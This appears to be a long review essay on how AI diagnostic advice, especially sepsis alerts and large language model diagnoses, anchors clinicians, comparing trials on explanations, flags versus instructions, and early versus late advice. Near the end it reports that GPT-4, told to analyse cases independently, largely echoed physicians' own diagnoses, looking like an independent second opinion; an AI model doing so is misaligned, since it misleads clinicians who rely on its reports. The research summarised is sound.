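An AI's explanation could help a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis or make it more convincing. In South Korea, Ahn, Park and colleagues randomly assigned 118 emergency, internal and family medicine physicians to work with AI diagnoses and explanations, with AI diagnoses alone, or without AI (*Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*). The physicians, all of whom had worked in an emergency department within the previous three years, diagnosed three written cases in which chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive lung disease or Crohn's disease had suddenly worsened.

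Physicians who used the AI agreed with its diagnoses more often than those who didn't. Reviewers also rated the AI users' diagnoses slightly more appropriate, at 4.07 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Showing the AI's reasons did not significantly change how much physicians trusted the system or how willing they were to accept its advice. But the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and they chose cases from diagnoses the system covered. The trial therefore shows that emergency physicians move towards an AI's diagnosis, but it does not show whether seeing the AI's reasons would stop them from following a wrong one.

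*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a US study in which 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, including its real mistakes, in one of three formats.

| Format | Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
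|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with brief reasons | 35% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 20% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, but they also received the most accurate advice from GPT-4. They still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but they had no significant advantage in another that included only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They also followed about as many wrong diagnoses as the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

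The result for the ranked list is more surprising, because doctors use lists of alternatives to avoid premature closure. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of these cases, and the correct one was further down the list in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities, but they did not test this. They also could not tell how often radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. The cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap.

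### Telling anchoring from automation bias

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish anchoring from automation bias. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the undiagnosed embolism sees an AI estimate that she has an 80% chance of sepsis, and he also settles on 80%. He may have given up a better estimate of his own, started from the AI's figure and failed to adjust it, or reached 80% independently. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what he thought before he saw the AI's answer. They can then calculate how far he moved:

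weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A clinician estimates the probability of a diagnosis at 20%, and the AI then estimates it at 80%. If he stays at 20%, the weight he gives the AI's advice is 0. If he moves to 50%, the weight is 0.5, which researchers often treat as a sign of anchoring. If he moves to 80%, the weight is 1 and he has adopted the AI's answer, which is an error of commission when the AI was wrong and he was right.

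Moving partway toward an AI's estimate can be reasonable. Someone who receives an independent estimate as good as their own should move about halfway toward it, which means giving it a weight of about 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave AI estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

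Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for some genetic tests. They counted how often an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold and the expert then followed the AI's estimate to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate among images with wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right. In another 29 assessments, the AI's estimate led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

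The researchers measured anchoring by calculating how strongly the second estimates depended on each expert's first estimate and on the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The experts therefore shifted their estimates towards the AI's far more often than they crossed the threshold because of it.

The two measures still overlap. An expert whose answer moves only from 24% to 26% when the AI gives 60% can count as a case of automation bias, while an expert who moves much further, from 5% to 24%, does not.

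The weight of 0.44 may also be too high, because no group made a second estimate without AI. When someone's first estimate is far off, a second estimate tends to be closer to the truth, and so often closer to the AI's estimate, even if the person ignores the AI. However, the experts also moved towards the AI, by a smaller amount, when it was less accurate than their first estimate, which is harder to explain this way.

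Neither measure shows whether doctors adjust enough when new evidence arrives, which is the most important question about anchoring in an emergency department. Researchers could test this by showing a sepsis flag to half the doctors, then giving all of them the same X-ray and leg examination findings. Suppose the doctors who saw no flag then estimate a 5% chance of sepsis. If the flag has the likelihood ratio of 5.3 used earlier and rests on information the doctors don't have, those who saw it should estimate about 22%. An average estimate well above 22% would indicate anchoring.

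Asking doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's also changes the situation under study. A flag at triage reaches them before they have an opinion, but committing to an answer first may lead them to defend it. Trials that vary whether the clinician or the AI goes first test directly whether the order matters.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the images, which raised the weight experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts overturned correct answers in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

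Under time pressure, experts still made smaller errors with the AI, averaging 12.2 points compared with 15.3 without it. Relying more on the AI when rushed may therefore be reasonable on average, even though it makes some individual errors worse.

Experience partly protected clinicians from following wrong AI advice in both the pathology and the mammography experiments. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI fell slightly as years of practice increased. Lower reliance may not always be an advantage, since experienced staff can also dismiss correct advice.

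Experts who felt confident in their unaided estimates later relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. In the second case, agreeing with the AI may have caused the confidence.

### Trials in which physicians did not follow the AI

The strongest evidence against widespread copying comes from real outpatient clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) randomised 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two groups talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and a third did not. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read this report for about 15 seconds before the consultation.

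The researchers then tested whether a classification program could detect from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance. They also compared the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately and found no significant differences. If the 111 specialists had routinely copied the chatbot's reports, their notes on patients who had used it should have been recognisable.

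Occasional anchoring would be much harder to detect, because the notes as a whole would look almost the same if the chatbot misled a specialist about one patient in 50. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. Tao and colleagues could not tell how much of this agreement would have occurred anyway, because patients in the control group had no chatbot report. The specialists don't seem to have ignored the suggestions, since 63 of the 111 named them among the chatbot's most valuable features. Consultations were 29% shorter with the chatbot, which could mean that specialists questioned patients more efficiently or that they stopped looking for other diagnoses sooner.

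Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have asked it poor questions, or anchored on their own first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions.

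### From written cases to the emergency department

A common objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong too often. It was biased or wrong in half the AI-assisted cases for clinicians in Jabbour's study and for the Pakistani physicians given flawed advice, and in 30% of the main set of mammograms. Imaging software for pulmonary embolism is wrong less often than that in some hospitals. Sepsis flags are wrong more often, since about four in five are false at the threshold that the San Diego hospitals used for COMPOSER.

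How often the software is wrong affects how much doctors trust it. Doctors who see many mistakes should become more cautious, so an experiment with many errors could understate how readily they follow software that is nearly always right. But emergency staff who see false sepsis alerts every shift may give each alert much less weight than a participant gives a polished diagnosis in a one-off test. A sepsis flag is also a weaker claim than most of the outputs in these experiments, which named a diagnosis or attached a number to it.

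Written cases also remove the need to search for findings. A case about the woman with the embolism would tell every participant that her left calf was swollen, whereas in the emergency department a clinician would have to uncover her legs and look. Written cases can therefore show whether clinicians give a finding too little weight, but not whether an AI diagnosis stops them from looking for it. If a wrong flag causes harm mostly by cutting the examination short, these experiments could underestimate that harm.

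The Spanish simulation partly avoids this problem because the physicians had to ask for the information they wanted. Their consultations were about 11% longer with the assistant, but they may have spent some of the extra time reading the screen. The published results do not show whether physicians asked fewer questions about other diagnoses after a wrong suggestion.

In another respect, the experiments may exaggerate the harm. They end when the participant gives an answer, whereas an emergency doctor gets blood results, watches how the patient responds to treatment and can ask a colleague. Within roughly an hour, and with the help of test results, doctors in the Minneapolis study caught about half of the sepsis cases they had first missed. A wrong AI diagnosis would do less damage if doctors also corrected themselves after a misleading flag. But that depends on someone ordering the right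 test. Blood results from the sepsis bundle could prompt a doctor to reconsider sepsis, but they would not show the clot in the woman's lung.

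## Does a prompt to consider a condition mislead less than a diagnosis or an instruction?

A prompt probably misleads less than an instruction, but the main evidence is an experiment on mental health emergencies, in which clinicians followed a biased AI's instructions but not its flags. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for sepsis or pulmonary embolism, or to have tested a "consider" prompt against a diagnostic statement.

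### Who has proposed softer alerts

Gabriel Wardi, an emergency physician on the San Diego team that introduced COMPOSER, told Brooks that he presented its sepsis alert to clinicians as a prompt: "It doesn't mean you start treatment, but you at least consider it." His reason was that staff in a busy department who have started treating a patient for one condition don't change course often enough.

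Kshatri warns emergency departments against treating AI sepsis alerts as "diagnostic oracles". He also wants every alert to have a defined recipient, an expected response and a route for escalation. An alert can meet these requirements and still leave the diagnosis open, as long as the expected response is to assess the patient rather than to start the sepsis bundle.

Two hospital physicians debate the same issue in The Hospitalist's *AI Alerts Versus Clinical Judgment*. Patel describes seeing a banner on a chart that marks the patient as high risk for sepsis, and thinking about why the alert fired rather than what might be wrong with the patient. Brodkin replies that alerts can also make a doctor reconsider a diagnosis. The article concludes that decision support "should guide attention, not dictate action". But Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics just because an alert suggested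 infection, so modest wording does not always prevent overtreatment.

Researchers who design decision support make a similar case. Sokol and colleagues object that most of these tools give clinicians "ready-made conclusions" that compete with their own judgement. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used the Epic Sepsis Model, four of them in emergency or intensive care. One said that a risk score might not change the decision, whether it was 10% or 90%, but that a simple reminder would be enough to make the clinician think about sepsis.

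Ly and colleagues go further and suggest that doctors see a patient's general signs and symptoms "rather than specific diagnoses", though they did not test this. "Consider sepsis" would not meet that standard, because it still names a disease. The triage notes in their Veterans Affairs study contained phrases such as "SOB/CHF", which mention heart failure without asserting that it is causing the symptoms. If doctors anchored on those notes, they could also anchor on a prompt to consider sepsis.

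### Flags and instructions in a mental health crisis

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people they classed as non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police for each one. The researchers advised participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

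One group worked without AI. The other four received suggestions from a language model, which was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. Two of these groups received instructions, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

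Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. When clinicians saw instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for the others. When they saw flags from the same model, neither difference was significant.

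Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly participants followed the AI. The table gives the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when it did not. A value of 1 means the suggestion made no difference.

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
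| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

For example, suppose 30% of clinicians would call the police about a particular man if the AI did not suggest it. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that 30% to about 55%, and 1.57 would raise it to about 40%. An odds ratio of 0.87 would lower the 30% to about 27%.

Replacing instructions with flags might also lead staff to act on fewer of the good alerts. When the model was unbiased, clinicians followed its flags less than its instructions (1.57 against 2.74), though the confidence intervals are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance. The gap for the biased model (0.87 against 2.82) is much too large to be due to chance.

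A flag would be clearly better if it helped clinicians reject bad advice while still accepting good advice. The clinicians' results suggest that it does, since they followed flags from the unbiased model but not from the biased one. However, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in 20. The non-experts largely ignored flags from both models, so flags may just make people less likely to follow any advice.

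Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have behaved this way because the biased model proposed calling the police more often, and they found that frequency unreasonable. If so, they were reacting to the number of flags rather than spotting the mistaken ones, which would be closer to alert fatigue than to good judgement.

### Why this is indirect evidence for sepsis and embolism

The flag and the instruction differed in content as well as tone. The flag was a claim that the man might be violent, while the instruction told participants what to do. A clinician could accept that a man might be violent and still think the police would make things worse, so declining to call them does not show that the clinician doubted the flag.

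The same gap between belief and action matters for the breathless woman with an undiagnosed embolism. Her doctor might read "flagged for sepsis risk" and withhold fluids, which would look like independent judgement, but still believe she has sepsis and never examine her leg. A softer alert may reduce unnecessary treatment without reducing anchoring on the diagnosis. The experiment measured only what people did, so it can't show what they believed.

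The instructions and flags also differed in content. When the model did not suggest police help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send medical help, while the flag groups saw no flag. The odds ratios for instructions therefore compare two opposite recommendations, while those for flags compare a flag with no flag. This would make instructions look more influential even if the wording had no effect.

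No group in the experiment saw a diagnostic statement, such as "this man is violent", or a request to consider the risk of violence. In an emergency department, the closest equivalents to the messages participants did see are a sepsis flag and an order to start the bundle, so the results provide little evidence on whether "consider sepsis" is safer than "sepsis".

The participants made one choice per call from a complete written summary and could not examine anyone, order a test or change their minds an hour later. Adam and colleagues measured how far participants followed the AI and whether they treated groups of men differently, but not whether their choices were right. The AI's errors followed racial and religious stereotypes that many clinicians know to guard against. Clinicians have no similar cue to doubt a sepsis flag caused by an embolism, because a mild fever and a fast pulse are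 good reasons to suspect sepsis.

### Showing information with or without a recommendation

A study of decisions about injured children gives some support to explicit recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and critical-care staff on 12 simulated cases. Participants heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

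Each participant handled three cases without AI and three with a display that summarised the findings as they came in. In the other six cases, the display also gave recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
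| Information and recommendation, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second result was statistically significant, but the direct comparison between the two displays did not establish that recommendations work while information does not.

The timing of the decisions gives another reason for doubt. Participants made most of their final decisions before the recommendation appeared, so it cannot have helped those decisions directly. Yet in cases with a recommendation, these early decisions were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when participants had information alone and 56% when they had no AI. The recommendation could have raised the 64% indirectly, because participants who later corrected a wrong answer no longer counted among the early decisions. But they made such a correction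 after a correct recommendation only 15 times in 306 decisions, so chance or differences between the cases probably explain some of the advantage.

Participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 2 of the 102 decisions with an incorrect recommendation. Most had already made up their minds, so the result might not apply to a sepsis flag that appears at triage.

The study also suggests that leaving out the recommendation does not make a display neutral. Few participants worried about the summaries, and one surgical resident expected them to be "pretty objective", but another participant pointed out that a summary could emphasise the wrong finding. A sepsis prompt that lists a patient's temperature and pulse but not her swollen calf could mislead her doctor even though every fact in it is true.

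### Accuracy signals and extra options

Qazi, whose earlier trial tested flawed ChatGPT advice on physicians in Pakistan, has since led a trial of one remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the suggestions, while the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of its reliability in each case.

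Three language models from different families produced the case rating, which appeared as a number with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry details, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), red meant the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They could earn up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and one point for each correct finding for or against a diagnosis, so the score depended heavily on the final answer. The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

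The benefit may be smaller when the AI makes its own mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors, so other language models could probably recognise many of them. Models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, so the light could be green when the advice is wrong. Two sepsis models that use the same temperature and pulse could likewise agree on a wrong answer.

Offering more than one option may also make doctors more willing to change an existing plan. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 402 US physicians, who each read two written cases, one about hip arthritis and one about back pain. They could keep the current treatment plan or choose an alternative. Physicians left the current plan in 44.0% of decisions when they were offered one alternative and in 62.1% when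 they were offered two or more.

The effect was larger in the back-pain case, in which an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead of an opioid. Physicians followed the suggestion 30.5% of the time when it named one drug and 56.4% of the time when it named several. Naming three or four drugs worked no better than naming two. The higher rate with several drugs contradicts an earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which a second option made physicians more likely to stay with the existing plan.

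Physicians in the trial were choosing between treatments, and the researchers told them that there was no single right answer. The alternatives were also similar drugs, whereas sepsis, embolism and heart failure require different tests and treatments. The trial makes it plausible that naming two other conditions would help a doctor move away from a diagnosis of sepsis, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often followed a wrong diagnosis when it came first in a list of five.

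Simply naming an option can put it in a doctor's mind. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors training in intensive care talked through their decisions about real patients with sepsis. For one patient, 12 of the 19 who saw an AI display that mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of those 12 went on to do so. Of the six who had no AI, one considered diuretics. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in how many considered them about 6% of the time. If the effect is real, it applies to every condition a prompt names, so "consider sepsis" should make doctors think of sepsis, just as adding "pulmonary embolism" should make them think of embolism.

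### One sepsis alert, rewritten

The table shows how the alert "Sepsis: start the sepsis bundle" could be reworded for the woman with the undiagnosed embolism. She is at triage at 10:00. Suppose her blood pressure is normal and she has told the nurse she has no cough, wound or urinary symptoms.

| Part of the prompt | What staff would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could this be sepsis? About 1 in 5 patients with this prompt have it. | Indirect |
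| What triggered it | Temperature 38.1 °C, pulse 112 | Untested as a remedy for anchoring |
| What is missing | Lactate, white cell count, chest X-ray, examination of the legs | Clinicians like the idea; effect untested |
| What speaks against sepsis | No cough, wound or urinary symptoms; normal blood pressure | Indirect, from very few doctors |
| Other dangerous causes that fit | Pulmonary embolism, worsening heart failure | Indirect and mixed |
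| What to check now | Look for a source of infection. Examine both legs and work out the Wells score. If there are signs of shock, call a senior doctor and start treatment. | Based on clinicians' complaints; effect untested |
| When it expires | At 11:00, or when the lactate result arrives. A doctor then records sepsis as likely, possible or unlikely, with a reason. | Untested |

The opening question follows from the crisis-call experiment, in which flags had less influence than instructions. The 1 in 5 figure is the positive predictive value from the earlier worked example, and each hospital would have to measure its own. Like ChatGPT's test accuracy in Qazi's trial, it lets doctors judge how much to trust the software before they read its suggestion.

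Showing the trigger lets the doctor see that the software used the same temperature and pulse he has already taken into account, so he is less likely to count them twice. It may do little else to prevent errors. In Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps of what the model had used did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. Sivaraman and colleagues also saw no influence on doctors from displaying the features that made a patient typical of similar cases.

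The list of missing information draws on SepsisLab, a prototype that Zhang and colleagues built after their interviews. It predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and shows the prediction's uncertainty range. It also ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty and shows the doctor how each result might change the prediction. Six clinicians who tried it responded well, but the study did not measure whether they made better diagnoses.

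SepsisLab chooses tests that would settle whether the patient has sepsis. Copying that approach could make anchoring worse, because the woman's doctor would have a list of useful tests that all concern the wrong disease. Her prompt therefore also lists the leg examination, which would help to reveal the clot. The software can detect that nobody has recorded examining her legs, even though it has no data showing that her calf is swollen. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that showing missing information might have made their participants consider whether to wait for more, although they did not test this.

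Evidence against sepsis belongs in the prompt because a doctor who has anchored is unlikely to look for it. In a small example from Sivaraman and colleagues, the display showed that one patient had a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids. This unusual finding led four of the five doctors who saw it to spend extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble. They decided that the valve problem had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid.

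The software must distinguish between a symptom that the patient denies and one that nobody has asked about, because an empty field isn't evidence against sepsis. Doctors may also not want this part of the prompt. Mastrianni and colleagues tried a layout that separated the findings for a treatment from those against it, but six of the nine physicians they interviewed preferred displays that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time.

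The prompt names only two other causes because Altinger and colleagues found no gain from offering more than two options, and because doctors might assume a longer list is complete. Applying the limit of two to diagnosis is a guess. Whether lists help at all, and whether the doctor should commit to a view before seeing one, are separate questions.

Five of the six clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed ignored the Epic score, partly because they didn't know what to do next when it was high or low. "Consider sepsis" on its own has the same weakness. The instructions on what to check address it, because an examination is a definite next step that remains useful if the patient turns out to have something else.

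The expiry time is meant to interrupt diagnostic momentum, so that staff do not treat the triage flag as a confirmed diagnosis once the woman reaches the ward. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes a related idea, the diagnostic time-out, in which some electronic records prompt clinicians to pause and reconsider. It also proposes software that would detect signs of premature closure, such as a rapid narrowing of the differential diagnosis.

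An expired prompt could mislead staff if they took its disappearance as good news. The software should therefore record that nobody completed the assessment and notify the senior doctor. Repeating the prompt would be a poor substitute. A clinician told Zhang and colleagues that staff could silence the Epic alert for 15 or 30 minutes before it fired again.

### Would staff ignore it?

Soft wording can be ambiguous as well as weak. One emergency physician told Mastrianni and colleagues that the label "medium risk" would leave him asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" An emergency physician in Zhang and colleagues' study said doctors in the department already face more than 20 interruptions an hour and treat inaccurate alerts as background noise.

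*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that systems designed to trigger immediate action offered speed and decisiveness but also raised concerns about alert fatigue and trust.

Whether a weaker response is worth accepting depends on which patients it affects. In the earlier example, 182 of 1,000 emergency patients triggered an alert. Of these, 20 had sepsis that staff had not recognised, and about 142 did not have sepsis. If an instruction led staff to treat 80% of each group, they would treat 16 of the 20 with unrecognised sepsis and about 114 of the 142 without sepsis.

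If a prompt lowered the treatment rate to 60% for both septic and other patients, staff would treat 12 of the septic patients and about 85 of the others. Four septic patients would wait longer for treatment, and about 28 other patients would avoid unnecessary treatment. The prompt would be better only if delaying treatment for one septic patient did less harm than treating about seven patients unnecessarily. That might be true when illness is mild but not when it is severe.

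If the prompt instead led staff to examine patients more carefully, they might treat 15 of the 20 septic patients and 57 of the 142 others. Only one septic patient would then wait longer, while 57 patients would avoid unnecessary treatment. The case for prompts is much stronger if they improve judgement than if they only reduce compliance, but the crisis-call experiment could not show which happened.

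Nurses and doctors may read a prompt carefully at first, but if every alert ends with "consider other causes, such as pulmonary embolism", they will learn to skip that line. A doctor in Sivaraman and colleagues' study asked why an AI display should list options that no reasonable person would choose. Use of a language-model tool in one emergency department declined steadily over four weeks, according to *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*.

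The software could reduce this risk by leaving out any line that contains nothing specific to the patient. Hospitals could also check whether staff still read the prompts. If doctors examine patients' legs equally often whether or not the prompt mentions embolism, the mention is probably having no effect.

### Septic shock and automatic protocols

A prompt that invites debate could be dangerous for a patient in septic shock. One intensive-care clinician told Sivaraman and colleagues that delay is probably "much more detrimental than being heavy handed up front". The rewritten alert is therefore for patients who may have sepsis but are not in shock, because the international guideline allows time to investigate in those cases.

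For a patient in shock, the software should issue an instruction, but not necessarily to start the whole bundle. The instruction could be to bring a senior doctor to the bedside immediately and prepare antibiotics, leaving the amount of fluid to the doctor. Adam Hart's patient had dangerously low blood pressure, but the instruction to give her fluids was still unsafe because of her kidneys. The instruction should also keep the line about other causes, since a large embolism can also cause shock. Doctors can give antibiotics while they look for a clot.

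Better wording will achieve little if a protocol starts the bundle every time the software flags a patient. In the account in Scientific American, Hart's charge nurse wanted the fluids given because the system had flagged the patient, and a gentler message might not have changed her mind. Clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study suggested that AI information was unlikely to change decisions already determined by guidelines and hospital rules.

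A hospital that adopts prompts would therefore also need to change what starts the protocol. The bundle could begin when a clinician records that sepsis is likely or that the patient is in shock, rather than when the software reaches a threshold. This extra step takes time. In the MetroHealth trial, patients with a visible flag received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, and a department could lose that whole benefit if its doctors take that long to reach a flagged patient.

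## Is it better for the AI to speak after the clinician, or to list alternatives?

Neither early nor late computer advice has proved reliably better. In three trials that compared them, the results differed by only three to five percentage points, and not always in the same direction. None of the trials tested deliberately wrong advice, so they cannot show which order best protects patients from a misleading flag. The most defensible approach is probably to show a broad list of possibilities early and hold back a single suspected diagnosis until the clinician has formed a view, but this is an inference from several kinds of evidence.

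An AI answer that comes first can widen or narrow a doctor's thinking. If the doctor treating the breathless woman reads a list that includes pulmonary embolism before he meets her, he may ask about leg pain. If he reads only "sepsis", he may look only for an infection. When the AI's answer comes second, he can compare it with his own independent view, but he may defend that view or use the AI only to confirm it. In interviews summarised by AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, some emergency physicians thought lists of possible diagnoses at triage could reduce bias, and others thought they could introduce it.

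### Trials of early and late advice

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could see its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using their usual references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers.

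The AI-first group scored 85%, and the AI-second group scored 82%, up from 75% before it saw the AI's answers. The adjusted gap between the groups was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several secondary comparisons.

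Physicians who had already committed to an answer were willing to change it. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

An older trial that did have a separate control group found little benefit from late advice. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested 297 general practitioners in England on nine simulated patients. One had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection. The doctors had to ask for the history, examination findings and test results they wanted. An early group first saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, in random order. A late group gave a diagnosis and then saw which other conditions their questions had not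 yet ruled out.

The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late list had no clear effect (1.10, 0.88 to 1.37). Doctors with the early list did not ask more questions or take longer, so they may have asked better questions or interpreted the answers differently.

*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) found an advantage for late advice. In the study, 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians worked through 16 written cases with Isabel, software that turns symptoms into a list of diagnoses. One group used it when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the other used it after reading the whole case. The early group listed slightly more diagnoses, but the late group's final lists were more likely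 to include the correct diagnosis.

| Trial | Measure | Without computer advice | Early or first | Late or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues | Correct diagnosis | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Sibbald and colleagues | Correct diagnosis somewhere on the final list | 21% | 25% | 30% |

The 21% in the last row is the late group's result after reading the case but before using Isabel. Among practising physicians alone, it was 25%, the same as the final result for those who had used Isabel early. Early use therefore seems to have helped mainly the students.

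In the trials, computer advice tended to help whether it came early or late. Their results on timing differ, possibly because the software had different information to work from. Kostopoulou's early lists always contained the correct diagnosis, whereas Sibbald's early group used Isabel with almost no information about the patient. A sepsis flag at triage uses more information than Isabel had, but it still comes before the examination and blood results.

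The best order also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that when the AI is right, doctors reach the correct diagnosis 92% of the time if its answer comes first and 88% if it comes second, and that when it is wrong, they do so 45% of the time if its answer comes first and 60% if it comes second. Showing the AI's answer first would then give better results overall only if the AI was right more than 79% of the time. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own in Everett's trial, which favours showing its answer first, but about four in five sepsis alerts in the San Diego departments were false, so those alerts would be better shown second.

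### When the AI adopts the clinician's answer

If the AI speaks second, the clinician can form an independent view, but the AI's own analysis may be influenced by that view. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case before considering what the physician had written. The researchers checked whether it did so in 29 encounters from each group, all drawn from two of the six cases.

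When the AI had not been given the physicians' answers, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 3% of the time, compared with 48% when it had. Complete overlap in the suggested next steps rose from 24% to 52%. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion, just as a doctor might when his own order for blood cultures raises a sepsis score.

Telling the software to ignore the clinician's view was evidently not enough. A safer design would have the software finish and store its answer before it receives the clinician's diagnosis. For a sepsis model, that means calculating the score before the doctor's orders reach it.

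### Listing alternatives in real emergency departments

Lists of diagnoses have done less well with real patients. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues tested Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments (*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, 2025). The departments alternated between periods with and without the software, in random order. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Doctors were supposed to consult Isabel straight after taking the history and examining the patient.

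The main outcome was any event that might indicate a poor diagnosis: death, unscheduled medical care or a changed diagnosis within 14 days, or an unexpected move to intensive care within 24 hours. It occurred in 18% of patients in each group (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). The diagnosis changed for 7% of patients with the software and 9% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

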